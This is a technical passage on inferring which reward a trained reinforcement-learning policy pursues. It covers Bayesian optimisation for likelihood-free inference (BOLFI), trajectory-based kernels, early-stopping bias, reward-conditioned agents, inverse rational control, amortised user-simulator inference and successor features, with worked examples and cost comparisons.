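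Recovery experiments are easier to run with trained agents than with people, because anyone who can train comparison agents can also train stand-in targets. The investigator trains extra agents on rewards from the candidate set, treats each agent's reward as unknown, and checks whether the method recovers it. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski used fixed penalties, which would be a poor choice here. Drawing each stand-in's reward from the prior lets the investigator check the method's probabilities as well as its best guesses. If the method gives its top candidate a probability of 0.9 for each of 50 stand-ins, that candidate should be correct for about 45 of them.

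Stand-ins from the same pipeline as the comparison agents test only the easy case, where the gridworld study succeeded. GRAQL did well when its training differed slightly from the observed behaviour, but did no better than guessing when the observed agent had a habit its own agents lacked. An investigator who is unsure of the target's network, length of training or mix of levels should train more stand-ins with each of these changed. If the method is right 45 times out of 50 with matching stand-ins but 30 times out of 50 when the network is a different size, a posterior of 0.9 for the real target warrants much less than 90% confidence.

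## Choosing which candidate rewards to train on

Comparing three candidate rewards with ten seeds each takes 30 training runs. A range of parameters can take thousands, because the total cost is

$$C = N K c,$$

for $N$ candidates, $K$ seeds per candidate, and a price $c$ per run. Suppose a reward has two weights, the investigator tries ten values of each, and a run takes six hours on one processor core. With ten seeds, the 100 candidates need 1,000 runs, or 6,000 core-hours. A third weight raises the total to 60,000. Keurulainen, Westerlund and colleagues (2023), in *Amortised Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation for User Models of Pointing*, describe the same difficulty in fitting simulated computer users to people, since each set of parameter values needs its own trained policy.

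In the menu-search model of Kangasrääsiö and colleagues, one run of 20 million training episodes took six hours. If rejection ABC had kept 0.2 per cent of its draws, as in the tuberculosis example, it would have needed 500,000 runs to collect 1,000 accepted values, or more than eight years on 40 cores. Kangasrääsiö and colleagues fitted their first parameter with 100 runs, which took 20 hours on 40 cores.

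### Bayesian optimisation for likelihood-free inference

They saved this time with a method called BOLFI, short for Bayesian optimisation for likelihood-free inference, from Gutmann and Corander (2015), in *Bayesian Optimization for Likelihood-Free Inference of Simulator-Based Statistical Models*. Rejection ABC learns nothing from one draw about where to make the next. BOLFI fits a curve to the discrepancies measured so far and uses it to decide which reward to try next:

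1. Train agents on a few rewards spread over the whole range, and measure each agent's discrepancy from the target policy.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the results. This is a probability distribution over curves, which gives a predicted discrepancy $\mu_t(\theta)$ and a variance $v_t(\theta)$ for every reward parameter $\theta$ after $t$ runs.
3. Find the $\theta$ with the smallest lower confidence bound, $\mu_t(\theta) - b\sqrt{v_t(\theta)}$. The bound is low where the curve predicts a close match, and also where too few runs have been made to rule one out.
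4. Train an agent on that reward, add its discrepancy to the data, and refit. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the budget runs out.
5. Turn the fitted curve into a posterior.

The fit depends on a kernel $k(\theta,\theta')$, which sets how closely the discrepancies at two parameter values should agree. A common choice is $\sigma_f^2\exp\left(-(\theta-\theta')^2/2\ell^2\right)$, where the length scale $\ell$ determines how far a result carries over to its neighbours. With a constant prior guess $m$ and measured discrepancies $\mathbf{d}$,

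$$\mu_t(\theta) = m + \mathbf{k}^{\top}\mathbf{K}^{-1}(\mathbf{d}-m), \qquad v_t(\theta) = k(\theta,\theta) - \mathbf{k}^{\top}\mathbf{K}^{-1}\mathbf{k}.$$

The vector $\mathbf{k}$ holds the kernel values between $\theta$ and the parameters already tried. The matrix $\mathbf{K}$ holds the kernel values between each pair of those parameters, with a noise variance $\sigma_n^2$ added to its diagonal to account for random variation in individual runs.

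For the last step, rejection ABC would count how many runs at $\theta$ fall within the tolerance $\epsilon$. BOLFI calculates that share from the curve:

$$p(\theta \mid \text{target}) \propto p(\theta)\, F\left(\frac{\epsilon - \mu_t(\theta)}{\sqrt{v_t(\theta)+\sigma_n^2}}\right),$$

where $F$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This step needs no more training, so the investigator can choose the tolerance after seeing all the results.

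### A search over one weight

In an invented example, agents cross levels where enemies block the direct route. They receive a fixed bonus for finishing, and lose $0.1(1-w)$ for every step and $w$ for every enemy they touch. The investigator wants to infer $w$, which may be 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The target policy takes the detour around the enemies in 60 per cent of levels. The discrepancy is the difference between this percentage and the comparison agent's.

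The first two agents, trained at $w=0$ and $w=1$, take the detour in 0 and 95 per cent of levels, so their discrepancies are 0.60 and 0.35. The Gaussian process has $m=0.5$, $\sigma_f=0.3$, $\ell=0.25$ and $\sigma_n=0.05$, and the search uses $b=1$, as Kangasrääsiö and colleagues did.

| Weights tried so far | Next weight | Predicted discrepancy | Standard deviation | Lower bound | Measured discrepancy |
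|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 0, 1, 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 0, 1, 0.7, 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| 0, 1, 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.03 | (next run) |

After two runs, the lowest prediction is at $w=1$ and the greatest uncertainty is at $w=0.5$. The rule chooses $w=0.7$, between the two. A larger $b$ gives more weight to uncertainty. Gutmann and Corander let $b$ grow during the search. For a single parameter, it rises from about 3.2 after two runs to 5.2 after fifty. With their setting, the rule would have chosen $w=0.6$ here. In the fourth round, the rule returns to $w=0.5$, which means training a second seed on the best reward so far.

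If the investigator stops before that run and sets $\epsilon=0.10$ with equal priors, the posterior is 39 per cent for $w=0.5$, 26 per cent for 0.6, 23 per cent for 0.4, and 5 per cent each for 0.3 and 0.7. This takes five runs, whereas training on all eleven weights with ten seeds each would take 110. But the posterior depends on the assumed length scale and noise. If changing the seed typically moves the discrepancy by 0.2 rather than 0.05, five runs are too few to support a posterior this narrow.

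The discrepancy also discards whether an agent takes the detour more or less often than the target. The agent at 0.5 takes it slightly less often and the agent at 0.7 takes it more often, so the best match probably lies between them. A curve fitted to the detour rate itself would show this. Gutmann and Corander mention a method by Meeds and Welling that models such summary statistics directly.

### Savings in other fields

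Gutmann and Corander tested BOLFI on a model of bacterial infections in day care centres, which has three parameters. An established ABC algorithm needed about 2.2 million simulations and 4.5 days on 200 cores. BOLFI used 1,000 simulations and took about an hour and a half on a desktop computer. The posterior means agreed, but BOLFI's posteriors were wider. After 50 simulations, its best estimate for one parameter was at the edge of the allowed range, and it moved inwards with more simulations. An investigator who can run only a few dozen simulations should therefore check whether the estimate has stopped moving.

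Simulations in other fields can be fast enough to run thousands of times. *Bayesian optimisation for likelihood-free cosmological inference* (2018) recovered a posterior precisely, including its far tails, with 6,000 simulations. At six hours each on one core, 6,000 training runs would take 36,000 core-hours. *Calibration-guided data fusion* (2025) applies BOLFI to the dynamics of virus infections and lists plasma physics and models of human decisions among BOLFI's other uses. It also notes that checking whether posteriors can be trusted takes hundreds of separate inferences. For trained policies, checking the method on fifty stand-in targets, with 100 runs for each, would take 5,000 runs. Saving every comparison agent reduces this number, since an agent trained for one search can be compared with any other target. However, few of the saved agents will have been trained on rewards far from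 the original target's.

BOLFI chooses runs one at a time, but a cluster can train many agents at once. Kangasrääsiö and colleagues started 40 of their 100 runs, one per core, at evenly spread parameter values before any result had come in. After that, they penalised values close to those still being tested and drew one value in ten from the prior.

### Few parameters and a smooth curve

The method works only when the reward has few parameters. Kangasrääsiö and colleagues used 100 runs for one parameter, 200 for two, 400 for three and 600 for four. The 600 runs took 37 hours on 100 cores. Gutmann and Corander expect difficulty in high dimensions, where the region of low discrepancy is harder to find. One remedy is to assume that only a few combinations of parameters matter. Without some such assumption, the method can't infer a reward represented by a neural network with thousands of weights.

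BOLFI also assumes that the average discrepancy changes smoothly with the parameters, which lets it use one run to estimate the discrepancy at nearby parameters. Rewards can violate this assumption badly. In a simple example from *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024), an agent at position $x$ receives a reward of $cx$, so it should go right if $c$ is positive and left if $c$ is negative. Changing $c$ from 0.01 to 5 doesn't affect the best policy, but changing it from 0.01 to −0.01 reverses the policy. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) proves more generally that when several actions are equally good under a reward, an arbitrarily small change to that reward can switch the optimal policy from one action to another.

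The same thing happens in the invented search. In a level where the detour takes ten extra steps, taking it reduces the reward by $(1-w)$ and touching the enemy reduces it by $w$, so the best route changes abruptly at $w=0.5$. An investigator who tested agents only in that level would find almost no difference between $w=0.1$ and $w=0.4$, then a sudden jump. A Gaussian process with a length scale of 0.25 would fit a gentle slope through the jump and give misleading predictions on both sides.

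Varying the levels largely solves this problem. The switch comes at $w=1/3$ with a detour of five extra steps and at $w=2/3$ with twenty. Across a hundred levels with different detours, the share of detours taken rises gradually with $w$. Averaging over seeds also smooths the curve, because agents trained near a switching point may or may not learn to take the detour, though possibly no single agent behaves like that average. When a jump remains, the investigator can fit separate curves on either side of it, as Gutmann and Corander suggest for discrepancies that behave differently in different regions.

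### Distant rewards with the same policy

Conversely, two rewards with very different parameters can produce the same behaviour. In *Efficient Exploration of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bayesian Optimization*, Balakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) found that their first attempt at this kind of search failed for this reason. One of their reward parameters added a constant to every step's reward. Changing it did not affect the policy but moved the reward far in parameter space, so an ordinary kernel treated the two versions as unrelated. The search then repeated training runs on rewards equivalent to ones it had already tried.

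Their solution is to measure the distance between rewards by how they score a fixed set of trajectories. For a demonstration $\tau$, they generate random trajectories $\tau'$ with the same starting state and length, and calculate

$$\rho_\tau(\theta) = \frac{\exp(R_\theta(\tau))}{\exp(R_\theta(\tau)) + \sum_{\tau'}\exp(R_\theta(\tau'))}.$$

If the demonstration earns 3 in total and two random trajectories earn 1 and 2, the result is 0.67. Adding a constant to the reward at every step raises all three totals equally, so the result doesn't change. Reward shaping also cancels if the trajectories are long enough. Repeating the calculation for several demonstrations gives each reward a list of results. The kernel compares these lists, so no agent has to be trained to compare two rewards.

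The table shows how often each method found a reward that trained a policy to earn as much as the demonstrator, and how many iterations it needed on average. Each iteration solves a full reinforcement-learning problem. The last row is Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian IRL.

| Method | Gridworld | Road network | Point-mass maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimisation, new kernel | 70%, 16 | 100%, 2 | 80%, 51 |
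| Bayesian optimisation, ordinary kernel | 50%, 30 | 80%, 10 | 20%, 28 |
| Bayesian IRL | 80%, 631 | 80%, 98 | not reported |

The results varied widely around these averages. In the gridworld, the new kernel took 16 iterations on average, with a standard deviation of about 16. Matching the demonstrator's return is also easier than identifying its reward. In the road network, any reward with the right trade-off between travel time and left turns explained the demonstrations.

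Some wrong rewards fitted the demonstrations better than the true one. In one task, a robot arm had to move its gripper to a target and was penalised whenever the gripper was more than a set distance away. By iteration 11, the search had found a reward with a suitably small distance. By iteration 90, it had switched to one with a large distance, which left almost any position near the target unpenalised. The new reward fitted the demonstrations better, but agents trained on it succeeded less often. An investigator should therefore report all the rewards that fit about equally well. Picking only the best fit also favours rewards that happened to get lucky random seeds, although averaging three training runs per reward, as Balakrishnan and colleagues did, reduces that effect.

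The new kernel ignores shaping, so it is better suited to inferring what a policy pursues now than which reward the developers used. But it still distinguishes between some equivalent rewards. Doubling the totals in the example raises $\rho$ from 0.67 to 0.87, although the optimal policy stays the same.

### More rewards or more seeds

With a fixed budget, each extra seed on one reward means one fewer run on another. For a short list of unrelated candidates, such as "coin" and "avoid enemies", a run on one reveals nothing about the other, so each needs its own seeds. Suppose discrepancies vary between seeds with standard deviation $\sigma$ and the candidates' average discrepancies differ by $\Delta$. For that difference to be twice its standard error, each candidate needs

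$$K = \frac{8\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

seeds. With $\sigma=0.10$ and $\Delta=0.07$, that is about 16. A difference of 0.30 needs only one or two. It therefore makes sense to give every candidate a few seeds, and then spend the rest of the budget on the close contenders.

On a smooth range, spreading the runs out is usually better. Training an agent at $w=0.45$ provides almost as much information about 0.5 as training a second agent at 0.5 would, and some about 0.4 as well. Gutmann and Corander estimated a whole one-parameter curve for the day care model from 50 simulations, whereas the standard method had used 300 simulations at each of 50 points. Their rule could get stuck on nearly the same value, so they added random variation to its choices.

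Relying on single seeds can still hide a serious problem, because the variance $v_t$ depends on which rewards the agents were trained on but not on the resulting discrepancies. If two seeds at $w=0.5$ give discrepancies of 0.05 and 0.45, $v_t$ is the same there as if both had given 0.25. Re-estimating the noise during the search helps, and Gutmann and Corander suggest replacing the Gaussian process with a Student's $t$ process, whose variance also depends on the results. Kangasrääsiö and colleagues fixed the noise variance at five times the variance of the curve, so that no single run could move the curve far.

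BOLFI usually assumes that this noise is normally distributed with the same variance everywhere, as *Multi-objective Bayesian optimization for Likelihood-Free inference in sequential sampling models* (2024) explains. The variation between seeds may not fit this assumption. In the earlier CoinRun example, the five "coin" agents had discrepancies of 0.70, 0.75, 0.65, 0.70 and 0.20 from the target. One of the five is within a tolerance of 0.25, but under a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, only 6 per cent of agents would be. A few repeated runs at two or three rewards, including the best one, would show whether the normal assumption is reasonable.

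### Stopping poor runs early

Bayesian optimisation already avoids some wasted training. *Misspecification-robust likelihood-free inference in high dimensions* (2020) points out that it stops proposing parameters in a region once other regions are very likely to be better. Stopping individual runs early would save more computation, but it favours rewards that agents learn quickly.

For example, suppose the investigator checks every agent a quarter of the way through training and halts those that look unlike the target. Agents trained on candidate A learn slowly. Eight of the ten would finish within the tolerance, but only two of those eight look promising at the check. Candidate B's agents learn quickly, and the four that would finish within the tolerance all look promising at the check. With full training and equal priors, A has a posterior probability of 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or 0.67. Early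 stopping lowers this to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4), or 0.33, so the investigator wrongly favors B.

The investigator can correct this bias by letting each unpromising run continue with a probability of one quarter and counting each one that continues as four runs. This makes A's count correct on average. Training A's ten agents then takes about as much compute as five and a half full runs, but the estimate is noisier because a few runs count for so much. Halting an agent because it closely resembles the target would cause a similar bias in the other direction, since the agent might have moved away from the target later.

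### Starting from a trained policy

A new agent can also start from the weights of one trained on a similar reward. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski suggest this to speed up their algorithm, since adapting an existing policy is generally faster than learning one from scratch. But the new agent may keep behaviors that training on its own reward alone would not have produced.

This matters most near a switching point. In the level with ten extra steps, an agent that starts from a policy trained at $w=0.4$ already takes the direct route. At $w=0.55$ the detour is slightly better, but the agent may try it too rarely to learn this. An agent that starts from a policy trained at $w=0.7$ may likewise keep taking the detour at $w=0.45$. The apparent switching point then depends on the direction of the search. Approaching the same weight from both sides or training a few agents from scratch near the best weight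 would reveal the problem.

Agents that branch off from the same parent policy are not independent seeds. Their discrepancies may agree closely merely because they all inherited some unusual behaviour from the parent, and a Gaussian process fitted to those discrepancies would underestimate the noise and give too narrow a posterior. Starting each seed's sequence of agents from a different parent keeps the seeds independent, although the discrepancies for neighbouring rewards within a sequence remain correlated.

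If the developers trained the target from a known earlier policy, the comparison agents should start from that policy too, because training them from scratch would add to the simulator error.

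## Training one agent for many candidate rewards

GRAQL trains one agent per goal, and BOLFI trains at least one for every reward it tries. An investigator can instead train a single network that takes the reward's parameters as an input and learns to act well under every candidate reward. Changing the input then gives a comparison agent for another reward with no further training. This is a form of amortisation, which means doing a large amount of computation once, during training, so that each later inference needs little.

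### A policy with the reward as an input

An ordinary policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ depends only on the state. A reward-conditioned policy $\pi(a\mid s,\theta)$ also depends on the parameters $\theta$ of the reward function. Training maximises its average return over a distribution $p$ of rewards:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p}\left[V^{R_\theta}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid\cdot,\theta)\big)\right].$$

At the start of each episode, the training program draws a new $\theta$ from $p$. It feeds $\theta$ to the network at every step and computes rewards with $R_\theta$. In the hypothetical search over the weight $w$ on avoiding enemies, the network might get $w=0.2$ in one episode and $w=0.9$ in the next. After training, the investigator freezes the network, sets $w$ to any value, and runs it in the probe levels. Trying a thousand values would give the whole discrepancy curve, which BOLFI had to estimate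 from five runs.

A large enough network with perfect training could hold a separate optimal policy for every reward. In practice, all the rewards share one set of weights. Skills learned for one reward help with others, but errors also carry over, and the agent may perform poorly on rewards that have low probability under $p$.

### Inverse Rational Control

*Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Schrater and colleagues, 2020) used such an agent to infer what an animal wants and believes. Inverse Rational Control (IRC) assumes the animal chooses the best actions according to its own understanding of the task, which may be wrong. The parameters $\theta$ therefore describe how the animal values outcomes, how it thinks the world responds to its movements, and how noisy its senses are. The experimenter knows the true parameters of the task, $\phi$,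 and has to infer $\theta$.

The test task comes from neuroscience. A target called a firefly blinks briefly on a virtual plane, and the agent has to steer to the remembered spot and stop there. There are no landmarks, so the agent must work out its position from the apparent motion of the ground. It keeps a belief $b_t$, which is an estimate of its situation and the uncertainty in that estimate. It updates this belief with an extended Kalman filter, a standard formula for combining predictions with noisy observations.

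Kwon and colleagues trained two networks, an actor and a critic. The actor takes the belief and $\theta$ and returns an action, while the critic takes the belief, the action and $\theta$ and estimates the expected return. They used a new $\theta$ for each episode.

The experimenter can record the states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$ but not the observations $o_t$ inside the animal's nervous system. IRC deals with this by repeating two steps:

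1. Using the current guess of $\theta$, sample $L$ sequences of observations that the animal might have had, and compute the beliefs that follow from each.
2. Adjust $\theta$ by gradient ascent to increase

$$\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\ln O(o_t^{(l)}\mid s_t;\theta)+\ln\pi(a_t\mid b_t^{(l)};\theta)\right),$$

where $O$ is the probability of an observation in a given state. The probabilities of the world's own changes depend on $\phi$ and not on $\theta$, so they drop out. Kwon and colleagues define the optimal policy as deterministic, which would give probability zero to every other action, so in practice the second term needs some assumed spread around the chosen action.

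Differentiating through the actor gives a gradient that shows how to change every parameter at once. This is an advantage over BOLFI, where each run returns a single discrepancy.

IRC's estimates closely matched the true parameters of simulated agents with 50 sampled sequences and 500 fireflies, each providing about 5 to 15 time points. The paper shows this in a plot but gives no average error. With more data, the likelihood surface became smoother and its peak moved closer to the true values.

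An earlier paper with the same title, by Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019), used the most probable observation at each step instead of averaging over samples. It also recovered the parameters of simulated agents, with 95 per cent confidence intervals based on how sharply the likelihood peaked. An even earlier version for discrete tasks, *Inverse Rational Control* (2018), inferred a simulated forager's parameters from 5,000 time points. A new agent with the inferred parameters behaved much like the original.

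Wrong beliefs and unusual preferences can produce the same behavior. An agent that stops short of a distant firefly may overestimate its own speed, or it may not consider the journey worth the effort. Daptardar and colleagues say that inferring beliefs and preferences together is ill-posed in general, but solvable if the model is constrained enough. Varying the distance would help, because an agent that misjudges its speed should also stop short of nearer fireflies. The same ambiguity arises when a trained policy sees only part of its environment, since it may run past a coin that is simply out of view. Daptardar and colleagues also warn that fitting the model to real data does not show that the animal belongs to the model class.

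Kwon and colleagues left applying their method to real animals for future work. Macaques and people have done the task in *Sensory Evidence Accumulation Using Optic Flow in a Naturalistic Navigation Task*, which made its data public but analyzed them with other methods. *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* estimates people's movement costs and internal models from how they track a moving target, but does not use a reward-conditioned network.

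### Simulated computer users

Researchers in human–computer interaction have fitted parameter-conditioned agents to people. *Speeding up Inference with User Simulators through Policy Modulation* (2022) trained one agent to point and click for a range of simulated users, who differed in eyesight, timing and how much they valued speed against accuracy. A second network takes these parameters as input and adjusts the features inside the main Q-network. Inferring the parameters of 20 people with this agent took less than a thousandth of the computation that existing methods needed. The inference recovered baseline values for two of three cognitive abilities, the noise in vision and the precision of the internal clock.

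Inferring each person's parameters still took an ABC search of an hour or two. In *Amortized Inference with User Simulations*, Moon, Oulasvirta and Lee (2023) replaced the search with a second network, a density estimator that takes behaviour $y$ and returns a posterior over parameters. They trained it only on simulated users. For menu search, they drew 262,000 parameter sets and simulated 256 trials with each, using one shared policy.

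The estimator learns an invertible function that turns the parameters into a vector $z$, given the behaviour. Training makes $z$ follow a standard normal distribution by minimising

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(\frac{\lVert z_i\rVert^2}{2}-\ln\left|\det\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial\theta_i}\right|\right)$$

over batches of $M$ simulated users. The first term pulls the vectors towards zero, and the second stops them from all collapsing to one point. To infer a real person's parameters, the program draws 1,000 random vectors and runs the function backwards, which gives 1,000 samples from the approximate posterior. This took about 10 milliseconds.

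Moon and colleagues tested the estimator on 100 simulated users with known parameters. The share of variance explained ($R^2$) was 0.74 for fixation duration, 0.87 for selection delay and 0.82 for menu recall, but only 0.33 for the ability to see neighbouring items. The same shared policy generated both these users and the training data, so the test could not reveal errors in that policy.

Data from eighteen real people provided a harder test. The table shows how far the average predictions were from the average behaviour on trials left out of the amortised fit. The baseline uses the parameter values that Kangasrääsiö and colleagues found with ABC.

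| Error in the average | ABC, one fit for everyone | Amortised, one fit for everyone | Amortised, one fit per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, target present (ms) | 77 | 66 | 44 |
| Time, target absent (ms) | 66 | 267 | 187 |
| Fixations, target present | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.002 |
| Fixations, target absent | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

The fairest comparison is between the two single fits, and neither is better in every case. For menus without the target, the amortised fit's error was four times the other's. The shared policy may have caused this, or the density estimator, which was trained only on simulations, may have handled real behaviour badly. Fitting each person separately improved most predictions. ABC would have required a new search for every person to do the same. Moon and colleagues also applied the method to 1,057 people typing on touchscreens.

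Keurulainen and colleagues also use a shared agent to choose experiments. They sample simulated users from it and train a second policy, the Analyst, to pick a sequence of trials that reveals each user's parameters. In one study, these parameters included a preference for accuracy over speed. An investigator could train a similar program to choose probe levels, using a reward-conditioned agent to simulate the possible targets.

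### New rewards without further training

A reward-conditioned agent covers only the family of rewards it was trained on. The goal of zero-shot reinforcement learning is to produce a policy for a new reward without additional training. *ODGR* does this for new destinations by mixing the Q-values for known destinations according to distance. It demonstrates this heuristic in a grid without obstacles. Successor features and forward-backward representations are more general approaches.

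Successor features apply when every reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R_w=\phi(s,a,s')\cdot w$, such as the numbers of coins and gems collected. For a policy $\pi$, let $\psi^\pi(s,a)$ be the expected discounted total of each feature after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following $\pi$. The policy's Q-value under any weights is then $\psi^\pi(s,a)\cdot w$. The investigator trains a few policies $\pi_1,\pi_2,\dots$ on different weights and stores their successor features. For a new reward, the agent takes the action

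$$\arg\max_a\,\max_i\;\psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)\cdot w.$$

If the successor features are exact, this agent earns at least as much under the new reward as any stored policy would, but it may still earn much less than the best possible policy. For example, suppose the left route from a junction leads to 10 coins and the right route leads to 10 gems. The middle route leads to a second junction, where the agent can take 8 coins, 8 gems, or 7 of each. The investigator has stored one policy that collects coins and another that collects gems, and the new reward pays 1 for either object.

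The best plan takes the middle route and earns 14. But each stored policy would collect only 8 objects after the middle route, so the rule values that route at 8 and the others at 10. The agent therefore takes one of the other routes and never reaches the second junction. An investigator who used this agent for comparison might wrongly reject this reward as the goal of a target that takes the middle route.

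Forward-backward representations do not need features chosen by hand. Training uses a large set of recorded transitions with no rewards. One network, $B$, turns each state into a vector. Another, $F$, learns to predict where each of a large family of policies will go, so that $F(s,a,z)\cdot B(s')$ approximates how often policy $\pi_z$ will later visit $s'$, relative to how common $s'$ is in the data. For a candidate reward $R$, the investigator computes

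$$z_R=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\big[R(s)B(s)\big],\qquad \pi_R(s)=\arg\max_a F(s,a,z_R)\cdot z_R,$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution of states in the data. If the approximation were exact, this policy would be optimal for $R$.

Because the vectors have limited length, different rewards can produce the same $z_R$ and so the same comparison agent. For example, "touch the coin" and "stand next to the coin" may be hard to tell apart if $B$ gives neighbouring squares nearly equal vectors. Investigators should compare the candidates' vectors before looking at the target. If two vectors are nearly equal, similar behaviour from their agents is not evidence that agents trained separately on each reward would also behave alike.

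### From behaviour straight to reward

Other networks predict the reward from behaviour without comparison agents. *Real-time 3D Target Inference via Biomechanical Simulation* (Moon, Liao and colleagues, 2024) trains a network on simulated arm movements to infer which target a user intends to select. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) uses examples of behaviour paired with known rewards. Its system, SRI, condenses several trajectories into one vector, and a second network uses that vector to predict the reward in any given state.

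Schwarzer and colleagues tested SRI on a simulated robot arm. In the hardest demonstrations, the arm's end circled a point away from the goal. The researchers then trained a new policy on each inferred reward and measured how close the arm came to the true goal. A score of 1 means the arm reached the goal, and 0 means it ended no closer than it started. The table gives the scores with 10,000 labelled states for each training task.

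| Training tasks | Reaching a point | Picking up and placing an object |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 320 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| 1,280 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| True reward, for comparison | 0.96 | 0.90 |

Three standard methods that imitate demonstrations scored 0 or less on both tasks. SRI also learned from gestures, scoring 0.82 when the arm only reached towards the place where an object should go, without picking the object up. On an older gridworld benchmark, SRI learned from 5,000 pairs of policies and rewards and came close to the maximum score for every kind of flawed demonstrator. It did worse when the labelled states left out regions that the new policy might explore, because the inferred reward could have false peaks there.

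Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, SRI's predictions converge to the average reward under the posterior. This average suits a robot that has to act on uncertain instructions, but it can hide the answer an investigator needs. If the behaviour supports "coin" and "right-hand end" equally, the average gives half the reward for each, which matches neither candidate. A network that returns a probability for each candidate, like Moon and colleagues' density estimator, avoids this problem.

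The proof also assumes that the behaviour at test time comes from the same distribution as the training examples. To infer a trained policy's goal, the network should therefore learn from other trained policies with known rewards. The robot demonstrations followed simple scripts, so 1,280 tasks were easy to produce. Training that many policies would take 1,280 runs, unless a reward-conditioned agent supplied the examples. In that case, the network would learn to recognise that agent's behaviour, including its errors.

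### The break-even point

Let a dedicated run cost 1 unit and a shared run $m$ units. The investigator makes $S$ shared runs with different seeds and wants to study $T$ target policies. Without the shared agent, each target would need $n$ new dedicated runs. With it, each needs only $v$ dedicated runs as checks. Ignoring the small cost of running finished agents, sharing is cheaper if

$$Sm+Tv<Tn,\qquad\text{or}\qquad T>\frac{Sm}{n-v}.$$

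Suppose a shared run takes as long as 30 dedicated runs. BOLFI would use 100 dedicated runs per target, and an investigator who shares still sets aside 20 per target for checks, so sharing replaces 80 dedicated runs per target. With one shared run, $30/80$ is less than 1, so sharing saves time from the first target. With five shared runs, $150/80$ is about 1.9, so sharing saves time from the second target onwards.

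If the investigator can reuse the dedicated agents for every target, $N$ candidates with $K$ seeds each take $NK$ runs in total, however many targets there are. With one shared run per seed and no checks, sharing then takes less compute only when $m<N$, meaning that a shared run is shorter than $N$ dedicated runs combined. With three candidates, it would have to be less than three times as long as a dedicated run. Two weights with ten values each give 100 candidates, so it could be anything less than 100 times as long.

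The menu-search studies allow a rough comparison of computing time. Kangasrääsiö and colleagues' largest fit took 37 hours on 100 cores, or 3,700 core-hours. Moon and colleagues report that their one-time training takes one to two days. They describe a workstation with 16 cores and one graphics card, so two days would be at most 768 core-hours plus the use of the card. Sharing one agent across candidate rewards therefore saved processor time even on the first data set. Two days is longer than 37 hours, though, so at that figure sharing saves elapsed time only from the second data set onward.

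A network trained on behaviour from dedicated runs has to be used on more targets before it saves any runs overall. If its training data takes 1,280 runs and it replaces 100 runs per target, the saving starts at the thirteenth target, even with no checks. If the data takes 320 runs, the saving starts at the fourth.

### How a shared agent differs from a dedicated run

The main objection to all these savings is that a shared agent may not behave as an agent trained on a single candidate reward would. A neural network's output tends to change gradually as its input changes, but the best behaviour can change abruptly. In the level where the detour takes ten extra steps, the best route switches at $w=0.5$, but choosing the wrong route at $w=0.45$ increases the loss by only 0.10 (from 0.45 to 0.55), so training only weakly corrects this error.

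Suppose the shared agent takes the detour 27 per cent of the time at $w=0.45$ and 2 per cent at $w=0.3$, while dedicated agents at both weights always take the direct route. A target that takes the direct route 20 times out of 20 should give no evidence about which of the two weights is right. But under the shared agent, the likelihood of those 20 choices is $0.73^{20}$, or 0.0018, at $w=0.45$ and $0.98^{20}$, or 0.67, at $w=0.3$. The smoothing alone would produce odds of about 360 to 1 in favour of $w=0.3$.

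Always taking the network's most probable action would fix this example, but it would not help if the network switched routes at 0.44 instead of 0.5, since the agent at 0.45 would then take the detour every time. Using levels with detours of many lengths makes such errors smaller, as it did for BOLFI. IRC partly relies on the smoothing, because a likelihood that is flat on either side of a jump has zero gradient there, so gradient ascent cannot make progress.

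The shared agent also lacks the target's training history. In the original CoinRun levels, the coin is always at the right-hand end, so the agent would not need to learn to use the input that distinguishes "coin" from "right-hand end". If it trains on levels with coins in other places, it learns to seek them, whereas a dedicated "coin" agent trained on the original levels might run past them. A shared agent is therefore better suited to inferring what the target pursues now.

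Even then, training on other rewards can change how well an agent does on a given reward. In the corridor of fifty squares, an agent rewarded only for reaching the coin may never find it. A shared agent that is rewarded for moving right in some episodes will learn to walk the corridor, and can then find the coin in the episodes that reward reaching it. It would look much more capable than the agent trained only on the coin. Conversely, a small network with too many rewards to learn may do worse on each than a dedicated network would.

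One shared run also has only one seed. If training goes badly, the agent's behaviour may be distorted in the same direction for many neighbouring rewards, and trying more values of $\theta$ won't show this. Several shared runs with different seeds help, but they may not vary in the same way as runs that each train an agent for a single reward.

### Checking with dedicated runs

An investigator can answer this objection by using the shared agent for the search and checking it with dedicated runs. The investigator chooses a few rewards, trains several dedicated agents on each, and measures whether the shared agent differs from the dedicated agents more than they differ from one another. The first rewards to check are the most probable ones and those on either side of an apparent switch.

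The checks can also correct the result. BOLFI's Gaussian process starts from a constant guess $m$ for the discrepancy. If the shared agent's curve replaces this constant, the dedicated runs only have to estimate the error in that curve. For example, if the shared agent has a discrepancy of 0.05 at $w=0.5$ and three dedicated agents average 0.15, the fitted curve rises by up to 0.10 there and by less at more distant weights.

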